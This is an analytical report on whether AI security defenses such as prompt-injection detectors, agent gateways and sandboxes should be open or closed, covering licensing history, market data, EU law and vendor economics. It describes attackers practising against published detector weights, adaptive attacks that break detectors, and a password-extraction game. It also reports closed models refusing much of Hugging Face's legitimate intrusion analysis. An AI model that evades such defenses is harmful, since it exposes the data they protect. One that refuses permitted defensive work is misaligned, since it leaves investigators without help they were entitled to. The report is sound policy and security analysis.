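Hugging Face first gave the log to two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026), because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. Analysis agents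 using the model worked out the sequence of events, identified the passwords and access keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* cites the incident as proof that defenders need powerful open models. It credits GLM-5.2 with helping to analyze and contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face credited the model only with the analysis. Hugging Face staff ended the intrusion by closing the original hole, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. They also wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

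Many of the companies in this debate have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that NVIDIA sells more chips when more models are in use, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them after release. The first Prompt Guard is a small example of how hard it is to update released weights. The alliance's partners also include Check Point, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell closed defenses, so joining it doesn't commit a company to publishing its own products.

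The incident is good evidence that defenders need control over their tools. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in an emergency because no outside company could refuse the work or see the data. That control also requires hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, so at one byte per parameter it needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. However, a small company might have to rent the machines, which would put its data on another company's hardware.

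The incident is much weaker evidence about whether defenses should be open. GLM-5.2 wasn't screening messages or limiting an agent's actions, so its use doesn't show whether attackers break published detectors sooner. A closed model could have done the same job if its maker had licensed a copy for Hugging Face's own machines, or had arranged in advance to exempt verified investigators from the safeguards.

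It does show how a false alarm can hurt users who can't change the defense that raised it. The safeguards on the closed models worked like a detector whose threshold someone else had set, and Hugging Face could not adjust them during an attack. To avoid this, a company needs a copy of the detector and permission to modify it. A vendor could give both to paying customers without publishing the detector.

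## How has the licensing of security software changed, and do AI defenses follow the pattern?

The owner of a program can withdraw permission to copy and modify it, but only for later versions. Earlier versions keep their license, so people who dislike the change can develop the last open version separately, which programmers call forking. Makers of security software have restricted their licenses several times since 2005. Their published reasons were mostly about resellers and cloud companies, and hardly ever about attackers reading the code.

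### Nessus and Snort

Nessus scans networks for known weaknesses. In October 2005 its main author, Renaud Deraison, announced that version 3 would be free of charge but come without source code. Deraison said 75,000 organizations used the scanner, according to *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005). Other companies were selling or renting appliances built on it, and Deraison wrote that "we have been fueling our competition". He called this a loophole in the GNU General Public License, although that license allows people to sell copies.

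Tens of thousands of organizations could read the Nessus code, but Deraison also complained that almost nobody outside the company had improved the scanning engine in six years. Fyodor (2005), who wrote the network scanner Nmap, thought this might be the most useful lesson of the affair in *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*. He kept Nmap open and asked its users to contribute more.

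Fendley (2005) reported in *GPL Nessus Forks* that volunteers had started open source forks within two weeks. Only OpenVAS stayed active, and Greenbone, the German company that now leads it, says little happened in 2006 and 2007. Greenbone was founded in late 2008 to sell scanning appliances. It and two partner companies first had to delete several thousand tests with unclear or incompatible licenses. Nessus and OpenVAS are both still actively developed. *Nessus Essentials*, Tenable's free edition, now runs for 30 days, scans up to five addresses and receives new tests 30 days late.

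Greenbone later had the same problem as Tenable when several companies built its scanner and its feed of tests into their own products and passed them off as their own. In 2017 Greenbone kept the software open but took over development of the feed. Free users, who had been getting every test 14 days late, now got tests daily with no delay, but no longer got those meant for enterprise products.

Snort is an intrusion detection system whose rules describe known attacks. Its maker, Sourcefire, restricted only the rules. From March 2005, other companies needed a license to redistribute new rules commercially, and paying subscribers received them five days before everyone else. Roesch (2005), in *Rules licensing changes*, blamed companies that sold Sourcefire's rules without helping to pay for them. In a second message, *License change clarification* (2005), Roesch wrote that the company spent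 millions of dollars a year on the research team and that each new rule set off more than 6.8 million tests on up to 15 machines.

Because Snort's engine stayed open, a competitor needed its own rules more than a fork of the engine. In January 2007, Sourcefire lengthened free users' wait for new rules to 30 days, citing contracts with key partners. Cisco now owns Sourcefire, and its *Snort Subscriber Rules License Agreement* keeps the 30-day delay and permanently reserves some rules for subscribers.

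The delay leaves free users without the newest rules for a month. It does little to hide those rules from attackers, who can buy a subscription.

### Elastic and Amazon

Security teams use the search engine Elasticsearch to look through logs for signs of an attack. In 2021 Elastic moved Elasticsearch and its companion program Kibana from the Apache 2.0 license to a choice of two restrictive licenses. The Elastic License limited hosting by competitors. The Server Side Public License allowed hosting but required the host to publish the source code of the software it used to manage the service.

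Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* attributed the license change to cloud providers that sold its products as a service "without contributing back". A second post, *Amazon: NOT OK*, named Amazon as the provider in question and accused it of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark since 2015 and letting customers believe that the two companies ran the service together. The new license could not resolve the trademark dispute, over which Elastic had already sued separately. The two companies reached an agreement in 2022.

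Amazon responded within about a week. AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* announced a fork under Apache 2.0, which Amazon also needed for its own services. The fork became OpenSearch and later moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects. The OpenSearch Software Foundation now reports more than 2 billion downloads and lists Amazon, IBM, SAP and Uber among its leading members.

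In 2024 Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License as a third license option, which made the source code open source again. Its founder, Shay Banon, wrote that the restriction had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was by then fully invested in its own fork. But according to Elastic's *FAQ on Software Licensing*, the ready-made releases remain under the Elastic License, so people who want an open source copy have to build it from the source code.

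### Vault and OpenBao

HashiCorp's Vault stores the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. In 2023 the company moved future releases of its products from the open source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License. Customers could still run and modify Vault for their own purposes, but others could no longer host or embed it in a competing product. HashiCorp objected to vendors that profited from open source work without making "material contributions back".

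HashiCorp also announced that competing vendors could no longer use its future bug fixes and security patches. Customers of a product built on an older version of Vault would therefore depend on that product's maker to find and fix the same flaws independently.

In late 2023, IBM engineers started OpenBao, a free fork of HashiCorp's Vault, from the last series of Vault releases under the Mozilla license. A few months later, IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp. TechTarget's *Nvidia adopts OpenBao, open source fork of HashiCorp's Vault* reports that one engineer at IBM, which now sells Vault, is still among the fork's core maintainers.

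Vault is much larger than OpenBao. HashiCorp had more than 4,300 enterprise customers in 2023. IBM released Vault 2.0 in April 2026, including a free Community Edition, and InfoQ (2026) reports that major versions now come with at least two years of standard support. Eight companies sell support for OpenBao, and NVIDIA joined its list of users in May 2026. OpenSSF's *Announcing OpenBao v2.6!* (2026) reports 42 first-time contributors to the August release. OpenBao's next version will include a redesigned form of a key-management feature from Vault's paid edition, and the project also plans to add short-lived credentials for AI agents.

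### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep searches source code for security flaws, using an engine and a large collection of rules. In December 2024 Semgrep (2024) announced that other vendors could not use its rules in a competing hosted service. The engine kept its open source license, the GNU Lesser General Public License. But according to Semgrep's release notes, the company also limited some fields in the program's output to users who logged in.

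In January 2025, about ten security companies responded by creating Opengrep, a fork of Semgrep's engine. Most were competitors that needed a scanner for their own products. One of them, Aikido, argued that the change would do little to stop rivals and would damage trust in open source projects generally. The fork gave the companies control over the engine and its output, but they still had to replace Semgrep's new rules or do without them.

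In its first year, Opengrep shipped 43 releases and was downloaded 1.74 million times, according to daily.dev's summary of the project's figures. Codacy, a code-checking service, announced in *Cloud February 2026* (2026) that it had switched to the fork because of the licensing changes. Mostrous says in *One year of Opengrep* that Semgrep then made some of the same technical improvements, including support for Windows. Mostrous writes for Aikido, but if the account is right, users of both scanners gained from the split.

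### What the companies were protecting

| Product | Year | What the maker restricted | Can outsiders still read it? | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus | 2005 | The engine | No | OpenVAS |
| Snort | 2005 | Commercial redistribution of new rules | Yes, late or for a fee | – |
| OpenVAS | 2017 | Tests for enterprise products | Not in the free feed | – |
| Elasticsearch | 2021 | Hosting it as a service | Yes | OpenSearch |
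| Vault | 2023 | Hosting or embedding it to compete | Yes | OpenBao |
| Semgrep | 2024 | Use of its rules in competing services | Yes | Opengrep |

In all six cases, the maker complained about other companies selling its work or aimed the new terms at them. None of the announcements claimed that secrecy would keep attackers out. Companies don't always publish their real reasons, but these companies had a motive to mention attackers if they could, because open source users would be angry regardless and protecting customers sounds better than protecting sales.

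Most of the changes also restricted use without hiding anything. An attacker can still read the code of Elasticsearch and Vault and the rules of Semgrep, so these cases are poor evidence that security companies have learned from experience to keep their designs secret.

Snort, OpenVAS and Semgrep all restricted their rules or tests and left the engine open. An engine can go for years without major changes, but new attacks require new rules, which a competitor can copy in seconds. In an AI detector, the equivalent of those rules is the supply of recent attacks and the weights trained on them. If detector makers follow the same pattern, they will probably keep publishing the surrounding code and delay or withhold the newest weights.

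A fork would then be of limited use, because people could copy and retrain the old weights but would need their own source of new attacks and someone to pay for the work. The forks that did well had support from companies that depended on the software: Amazon for OpenSearch, IBM's engineers at first for OpenBao, and a group of vendors for Opengrep. OpenVAS was nearly idle until a company adopted it.

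### Closing code because AI finds bugs

One company, the scheduling software maker Cal.com, did name attackers as its reason for closing its source code in April 2026, after five years as an open source business. Pumfleet, a co-founder, wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that attackers could now point an AI model at public code and scan it systematically for flaws, which had once required a skilled person and a lot of time. Pumfleet compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under the MIT License, and hopes to reopen the main product one day.

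Cal.com sells calendar software, and no maker of a security product seems to have closed its code for the same reason. But the argument would apply equally to a gateway for AI agents, which is also ordinary code that protects other people's data.

FOSS Force replied that closing the source no longer hides much, because AI can read compiled programs too. It cited a test in which a model analyzed the machine code of a 1986 Apple IIe program, worked out its logic and found a bug. As with detectors, the argument applies more to software that customers install than to a hosted service like Cal.com's.

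For hosted code, AI may even strengthen the case for closing the source. Anderson doubted that a vendor's few employees could match the testing done by outsiders, but a vendor can now buy extensive testing from AI models and give them full access to the code in private. The vendor then depends less on volunteers, provided it runs the tests and fixes what they find. However, Pumfleet reported that each commercial AI scanner found different flaws, so the company could not tell when its code was safe.

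Cal.com's decision probably hid less than the announcement suggests. It's FOSS points out that the production code already differed from the public version, after major rewrites of how it signs users in and handles their data. Attackers who read the public code were therefore not seeing exactly what Cal.com ran. Any flaws in the parts that Cal.com did not rewrite may still be visible in Cal.diy.

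Pumfleet's main example, a 27-year-old flaw in a BSD operating system for which AI produced working attacks within hours, can also be read more hopefully. According to It's FOSS, the system was OpenBSD, Claude Mythos found the flaw, and the project has since repaired it. Mosk's study of early access to the same model, in which more published flaws did not lead to more exploited ones, fits this reading.

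The right reading may depend on how quickly projects fix flaws. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, apenwarr (2026) introduced an interview with Cal.com's chief executive by writing that AI could now produce fixes faster than people could review them, and suggested using AI for the reviews too. A small project that receives hundreds of valid reports in a month may leave many known flaws unfixed, and attackers with the same tools can find them.

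Snort's developers dealt with the problem while keeping their code open. In October, they announced that they had temporarily stopped publishing releases while they reviewed the code and repaired flaws, including some reported by AI-assisted tools (Snort, 2026). They then released the repairs together in version 3.12.4.0. A pause like this keeps attackers from studying each repair as it appears, but users wait longer for the first repairs. On the same day, the developers ended all support for Snort 2. Its code remains public, so anyone can search it for flaws that the developers will no longer repair.

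### Are AI defenses still in their open years?

The Agent Security Index, which gives a rough picture of the current market, listed 83 tools on October 24, 2026. Of these, 21 were purely open source and 16 combined an open source edition with a commercial offer. The proportions vary widely by category.

| Category | Tools | Open source or with an open edition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways and scanners for the Model Context Protocol | 14 | 11 | 79% |
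| Audit and observability | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Testing tools | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Detectors and similar filters | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Agent identity and authorization | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| Runtime platforms | 12 | 1 | 8% |

This is one directory's count, and it depends on what its editors noticed and how they classified it.

The index lists licenses for 36 tools. Twenty use Apache 2.0 and 12 use MIT, so 32 of the 36 have permissive licenses. One uses the GNU General Public License, one uses the Affero version, and one uses the MIT License with an exception for certain folders, which is a common way to license paid features separately. Only one uses the Elastic License, so restrictions like those Elastic and HashiCorp adopted are rare among these tools.

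By November 20, the open share had fallen from 44.6% to 41.2%, or 42 of 102 tools. The decline seems to come from the kind of product that joined the list, assuming that the index counted open tools the same way both times. Of the 19 additional tools, 11 are runtime platforms, a category in which nearly all tools were closed in October. If every category had kept its October open share, the November list would contain about 43 open tools, close to the actual 42.

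These figures can't yet show whether AI defenses will close later. Nessus was open for at least seven years before Tenable closed the engine, Elasticsearch for 11 before Elastic changed its license, and Semgrep for about five. The Model Context Protocol dates only from November 2024, so the gateways built for it have had little time to attract the resellers that drove the earlier changes. Changing the gateways' licenses would be easy, because a company that owns an Apache-licensed gateway can release its next version under any license, and can include most outside contributions as long as it keeps the required notices.

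Detectors and runtime platforms don't fit the pattern well, because most of them started as hosted or commercial products and were never open. Among the five detectors that the index classed as open in October, neglect has so far been a bigger problem than relicensing. Protect AI archived LLM Guard, and Vigil's developers last changed its code in January 2024.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law now imposes different duties depending on these choices. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software that companies supply commercially in the EU, including defenses that customers install on their own machines. The main duties fall on manufacturers, which include any company that sells software under its own name. A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and handle flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. Since September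 11, 2026, it has also had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act treats open source stewards more lightly. These are organizations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. A steward needs a written security policy, must cooperate with the authorities, and must report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. It can't be fined for breaking these rules. Individual volunteers who make no money from their code have no such duties.

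A company can't avoid a manufacturer's duties by publishing the source code of a product it sells. Makers of products that the Act classes as important, which include firewalls and intrusion detection systems, generally face stricter checks, in some cases by an outside body. But if such a product is open source, its maker may assess it internally, as long as the maker publishes the technical documentation. The license has to let people freely use, modify and redistribute the software, so the Elastic License and the Business Source License would not qualify. How much this matters for AI defenses depends on whether the authorities count a gateway for agents as a firewall.

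The Act also addresses part of the complaint that led to the license changes. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open source component of its product must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it writes. From December 2027, a vendor that sells an appliance built on someone else's open gateway will have to share at least its security fixes, though not its revenue, which was the larger grievance.

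The Act is hard to apply to detectors. It requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, that definition could include every reworded message known to get past a detector, in which case no current detector could comply. The authorities will probably have to distinguish flaws in a detector's code from ordinary classification errors.

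A detector offered purely as an online service is mostly outside the Act, which covers remote processing only when it is part of a product. Other EU rules apply to cloud providers. The Act therefore gives a vendor that wants to avoid a manufacturer's duties more reason to host its detector than to open or close the code.

Makers of gateways can also give their project to a foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, has hosted agentgateway since June 2026. The foundation would then normally have a steward's lighter duties, while companies that sell products based on the gateway would be responsible for those products as manufacturers. Any one company would also find it harder to change the license later, as HashiCorp did with Vault.

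## How do vendors make money from defenses, and what does that lead them to open?

Security companies that restricted their licenses did so mostly to protect income. How a vendor earns money should therefore help predict which parts of an AI defense it publishes. A vendor can give away anything that brings in customers for something else it sells, but it has to hold back at least one thing that customers need and can't get from a competitor.

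### What each business model keeps scarce

Lakera, a startup, sold its detector as a hosted service. Customers of such services pay by subscription or for each text they submit. The vendor has to keep the detector's weights private, because if they were public, any hosting company could offer the same detector, and competition should push the price toward the cost of computing. Groq, for example, charges a low price to run Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose weights are public.

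A detector's weights go out of date as attackers change their methods, so a hosted one also needs a supply of new attacks. Lakera collected many attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Check Point, which bought Lakera, says the game has produced more than 80 million attack patterns. According to Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*, Gandalf is also a commercial service for large companies.

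The company can offer the game for free because it only needs to keep the players' messages to itself. A competitor could build a similar game but would have to attract its own players. The number of messages is a poor measure of their value, though, because many players probably try the same tricks. Talking a chatbot out of a password also differs from planting instructions in an invoice. Customers' own traffic is closer to what a mail assistant handles, but some customers forbid the vendor from keeping it.

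In an open core business, the free version has to be good enough for developers to adopt, and the company charges for features that only large organizations need, such as central management. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, followed this model. It began as an open source framework and later grew into a commercial platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Guardrails AI did much the same with its framework for checking a model's inputs and outputs. Rajpal's *Meet Guardrails Pro* describes a paid version that ran inside the customer's own cloud account and came with fast hardware and a private library of checks.

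Palo Alto Networks sells its AI defenses as part of its Prisma AIRS platform. A bank that already buys firewalls from the company may add the AI defenses without comparing their detectors with competitors'. The company can then publish individual pieces, as long as the full combination remains hard to get elsewhere. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists two open source tools from Palo Alto Networks, Agent Guard and Agent Watch, that help developers with tasks such as safely retrieving an agent's passwords and keys.

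Companies that sell something other than security have the most reason to publish whole defenses. NVIDIA gives away OpenShell, NeMo Guardrails and a testing tool called Garak, and makes its money from chips. Amazon, which rents out computers, publishes Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. OpenAI sells access to its models and gives away the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard. If free defenses make companies more willing to run agents, all three sell more of what they charge for. A popular free tool can also lead other companies to build on its maker's software. Cisco's DefenseClaw, for example, runs on top of OpenShell.

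### What happened to the open code after acquisitions

Larger companies have bought many of these startups. On October 24, 2026, the Agent Security Index had acquisition records for 23 of its 83 tools, and 14 of those records date from 2026. Two of the 23 records are for the same deal, the purchase of Protect AI.

Open code doesn't seem to deter acquirers. Of 12 audit and observability tools, nine had an open edition and six had an acquisition record. Of 12 runtime platforms, one had an open edition and two had an acquisition record. These samples are so small that the pattern is a hint at most. An acquirer that could copy the code for free may still pay for the developers who understand it, the customers who use it and control over the next version.

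| Company | Buyer | Deal announced | Open source product | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | LLM Guard | Archived in July 2026 |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | 2025 | Scanner for agents' tools | Now Snyk Agent Scan |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | None (its main detector is proprietary) | Detector renamed Check Point AI Guardrails |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Testing tool | OpenAI promised to continue it |
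| Guardrails AI | Harvey | September 2026 | Framework for checking inputs and outputs | Harvey announced no plan for it |

The index lists 23 acquisitions but leaves out Snyk Agent Scan, because it records only that the project's code moved to Snyk. The number of tools that changed owners is probably a little higher.

Check Point paid $300 million for Lakera, which had about 70 employees. *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* describes the plan to combine Lakera's products with Check Point's own in a single platform. Lakera's customers kept a detector under a new name, and the acquisition did not remove an open version because none existed.

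Users of LLM Guard lost out because Palo Alto Networks already sold similar protection in Prisma AIRS and had little commercial reason to maintain a free toolkit. Ben calls this a familiar path for venture-backed open source projects. Helicone, an open tool for monitoring AI applications, went into maintenance mode after it too was acquired.

Promptfoo's users received clearer promises. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, and continue the open source project. It also pledged to keep the current license, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo wrote that about 130,000 developers used the tool each month and that it would keep supporting models from many companies.

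That last promise matters because developers use Promptfoo to test models that compete with OpenAI's. If the tests began to favor OpenAI, outsiders could see this in the code and maintain a fairer fork. They could do neither with tests that existed only inside Frontier.

Harvey sells AI agents for legal work, and it wanted the Guardrails AI team for its own product. Harvey (2026) announced that the team would start on Harvey's projects immediately. In the announcement, Harvey noted that people download the open framework more than 250,000 times a month, but the company did not commit to maintaining it.

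Users of that framework are better off than they would have been a year earlier, because they can install and run its checks without the company's servers. Before the deal, Guardrails AI had already begun to retire its private package registry and hosted checks, with a final cutoff of August 6, 2026, and had moved the checks to PyPI, a public package catalog. The framework's Apache 2.0 license also lets anyone continue the work. Snyk rated the framework's maintenance as healthy before the deal, but warned that someone had once published compromised versions of it. Someone else will have to watch for such tampering if the original team stops.

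### Why buyers may not pay for a better detector

Buyers often can't see what these products cost. Of the 62 tools in the October index that were not purely open source, 38 had no public price that the editors could verify. The same was true of 8 of the 12 detectors and similar filters. Missing prices make the products harder to compare, though they don't necessarily mean the products are expensive.

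It is even harder to see how well the products work. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half of all detectors are good. A good one is worth $100,000 a year to a company and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply. A poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good detectors lose money at that price, so they leave the market or cut quality. Buyers then expect only poor detectors and pay at most $20,000.

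If a share *q* of detectors are good, a buyer will pay up to 100,000*q* + 20,000(1 − *q*) dollars. That covers the cost of a good detector only if *q* is at least 62.5%. Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), arguing that if buyers can't recognize a secure product, its maker can't recover the cost of making it secure.

Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of their goods, but makers of AI defenses may not. The developers whose defenses Nasr and colleagues broke may well have believed their own static tests, so a buyer can't rely even on an honest vendor.

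Advertised accuracy figures aren't enough to show how well a detector will work in practice. When Check Point announced the Lakera deal, it claimed detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5%. The detection rate depends on which attacks the vendor tested and whether those attacks were adapted to the detector. The usefulness of the alerts also depends on how rare attacks are. If one message in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that performs exactly at those limits raises about 50 false alarms for every attack it catches.

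Even after using a detector, customers may not learn how well it works. A company whose mail assistant goes a year without a theft may have a good detector, or it may not have been targeted by a capable attacker.

### Openness, audits and guarantees

Publishing a detector lets buyers test it on their own mail. Mozilla.ai's comparison revealed PIGuard's many false alarms this way. But few companies have staff who can carry out an adaptive attack, so most would depend on tests by others. A vendor that releases its weights to prove its detector is good also lets other companies host the same detector for less, which reduces the reward for quality. Publishing therefore works better for vendors like NVIDIA, which make their money from other products.

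An independent audit could measure a closed detector without releasing it. The auditor would have to attack it adaptively with a stated budget, count false alarms on ordinary messages, and repeat the test after major updates. A static test would add only an outside endorsement to the vendor's existing claims. If the vendor pays for the audit and chooses the auditor, it can choose a lenient one.

A guarantee makes a vendor pay when its detector fails. Suppose a vendor promises each customer $50,000 for every successful attack. If its detector lets one attack through per customer every ten years, the guarantee costs an average of $5,000 per customer per year. A vendor whose detector fails once a year would owe ten times as much, so it could not afford to match the offer. Buyers could then judge a detector's quality from the guarantee without testing it.

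Customers who use the same detector are vulnerable to the same attacks. If one message works against 1,000 customers, the vendor owes $50 million, a sixth of what Check Point paid for Lakera. A small vendor could go bankrupt just when its customers needed the money. The vendor and customer might also disagree about whether the detector, the agent's model or carelessly set permissions caused the theft.

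Guarantees suit system-level defenses better. The maker of a gateway can promise that an agent will never send mail to anyone outside an approved list, and the customer can check its mail logs to see whether the promise was kept, without knowing how many ways there are to word an attack.

### Schulhoff's criticism of the industry

Sander Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that vendors sell detectors by frightening customers. In this account, a vendor runs automated attacks on a company's AI application, shows the alarmed security chief the results, and offers a detector as the solution. Schulhoff, whose HackAPrompt contest collected more than 600,000 attacks, points out that such attacks work against every current language model, so the results don't show that the customer is unusually vulnerable. Schulhoff admits that this account of the sales process is somewhat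 speculative, but says that people in the industry have privately shared similar doubts about whether the products work.

Schulhoff criticizes vendors for usually relying on static tests, and the criticism has good support. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Schulhoff co-wrote, showed how misleading such tests can be.

Two other arguments are weaker. Schulhoff writes that nobody can test a meaningful share of possible prompts, because their number has a million zeroes. That is true, but most of those prompts are nonsense, and a defender cares about how long an attacker needs to find one that works. Schulhoff also reports that detectors did not discourage contestants, even when the detectors took longer to get past. But contestants came to break the defense and had nothing to lose. A real attacker who could choose an easier target, or whose accounts the vendor could close, might give up sooner.

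Schulhoff thinks that most companies don't need a detector. He argues that a chatbot that can't act or read private data can do little harm, and that ordinary permissions and sandboxes protect most other applications. But the estimate that 99% of deployments have nothing to worry about comes without data, and Pirch and colleagues found that such protections often fail in practice. Schulhoff advises companies to hire or train an expert, and he sells courses, private testing and consulting. He does see value in the industry's products for logging, compliance and governance.

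A vendor's best answer is that a detector can be worth buying even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Meta argued something similar for its first Prompt Guard, and Check Point adds that Lakera's platform keeps adapting to new attacks. If a company expects to lose $500,000 a year to planted instructions, for example, a detector that prevents 30% of those losses is worth up to $150,000 a year, minus the cost of blocking harmless messages.

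This answer is sound, but it supports a more modest product than vendors advertise. The 30% has to come from attacks that the company's permissions would have let through, and only adaptive tests or field data can supply that number. A vendor making this case would also have to stop implying that the 98% detection rate applies to every attacker.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that want to build defenses for software and AI agents in the open. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) named 37 partners that day, including NVIDIA and the foundation itself. The alliance had more than 120 partners by August 4, and NVIDIA listed 122 on October 25.

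NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need models and tools they can inspect, change and run on their own machines, and that depending on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It calls on governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", avoid blanket restrictions, and invest in shared test data and attack simulators. It also accepts that the world needs closed models.

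The members contribute to many parts of an agent's defenses. HPE works on SPIFFE/SPIRE, a way to verify the identity of agents and other software. Hugging Face offers Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights and can't carry hidden code. Mistral released the weights of a detector called Shieldstral under Apache 2.0. Uber published key parts of a system that reconstructs what its agents did in more than 200,000 sessions a day.

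HPE sells computers and Uber sells rides, so neither gave up a product by publishing these tools. Companies that sell security were more selective. CrowdStrike, for instance, published research and reported that it was training an open NVIDIA model to write queries for its commercial Falcon software. These contributions fit the wider pattern of companies publishing work that supports their business while keeping the products they sell closed.

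NVIDIA's launch announcement included no charter, so it didn't specify who would make decisions or what members had to publish. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the Linux Foundation took over governance from NVIDIA on September 2, five weeks after the announcement, with plans that include an exchange for reports of AI incidents. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, work on standards or help advise governments, but it sets no minimum contribution, so a company can join without opening any of its products.

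Several leading AI developers did not join. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent at the launch, and neither they nor Meta were on the October list. Some of them had already joined a security group with similar aims. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA among that group's founders.

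The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation* attributed Anthropic's absence from the alliance to Dario Amodei's concerns about open-weight models. But Amodei's published statement was about a separate letter, in which technology companies urged Washington not to restrict these models, and it did not mention the alliance.

### Can revenue explain the positions?

Axios observed that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights. NVIDIA and Anthropic both fit this pattern. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed models from competition, which Amodei denied. But OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and both signed the letter that Anthropic declined to sign. Signing a letter requires little of a company, so income may predict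 what companies release better than which statements they support. A company's source of income also doesn't show whether its argument is right.

Amodei's main argument, in the statement Anthropic published on July 27, is that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. He adds that it is very difficult to monitor how people use released models or to keep safeguards on them. The Linux Foundation, on the other side of the debate, agrees that no single developer can control released weights but disagrees with him about how much that matters.

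It matters a great deal for a general model that could help someone make a weapon once its safety training is gone, but much less for a small detector. The only danger in publishing Prompt Guard's weights is that attackers can practice against them, and its users can switch to a newer version. Publishing a gateway is even less of a problem. NVIDIA asks governments to treat both open models and open security tools as defensive assets, but the case for publishing a gateway doesn't apply to the most capable models.

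NVIDIA replies that attackers misuse closed models too. They do, but only the operator of a closed model can still close accounts and update its safeguards. That advantage may be short-lived, because open-weight models trail the best models by only a few months in cybersecurity, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*. Keeping a model closed might then delay attackers by months, which is useful if defenders spend that time fixing flaws.

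Amodei does not want a ban, and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing before release is reasonable because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. NVIDIA also calls for rigorous evaluation in its announcement.

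The letter's supporters and Amodei disagree more about who gains from wide access. The supporters expect defenders to benefit more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defense takes years. Software favors defenders more because a vendor can often release a fix in days. Mosk's study of Claude Mythos Preview supports this, but the companies in that study had the model before the public did, and a developer can give defenders that head start only while it still controls the weights.

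## Which parts of a defense can be open while others stay secret?

A vendor can decide separately whether to make each part of a defense open. One test, drawn from Swire's model, compares what defenders and attackers would learn from the part. Another, drawn from Kerckhoffs's principle, is how quickly its owner could replace it after a leak. The table applies both tests to six parts of a typical defense for AI agents.

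| Part | Who gains from release | What attackers gain | Replacing it after a leak | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement code (gateway, sandbox, permission checks) | Customers and reviewers, who can check that it works as promised | A chance to find programming errors | Days to write a fix, longer for everyone to install it | Open, because its limits hold even when attackers know them |
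| Detector weights | Testers, and companies that can't send their mail to a vendor | Unlimited private practice | Weeks or months, and the new version may share old weaknesses | Closed if the vendor hosts the detector and acts on the attacks it sees |
| Thresholds and settings | Few people besides the customer | The score to stay below, or the approved accounts worth taking over | Minutes | Private to each customer, with published defaults |
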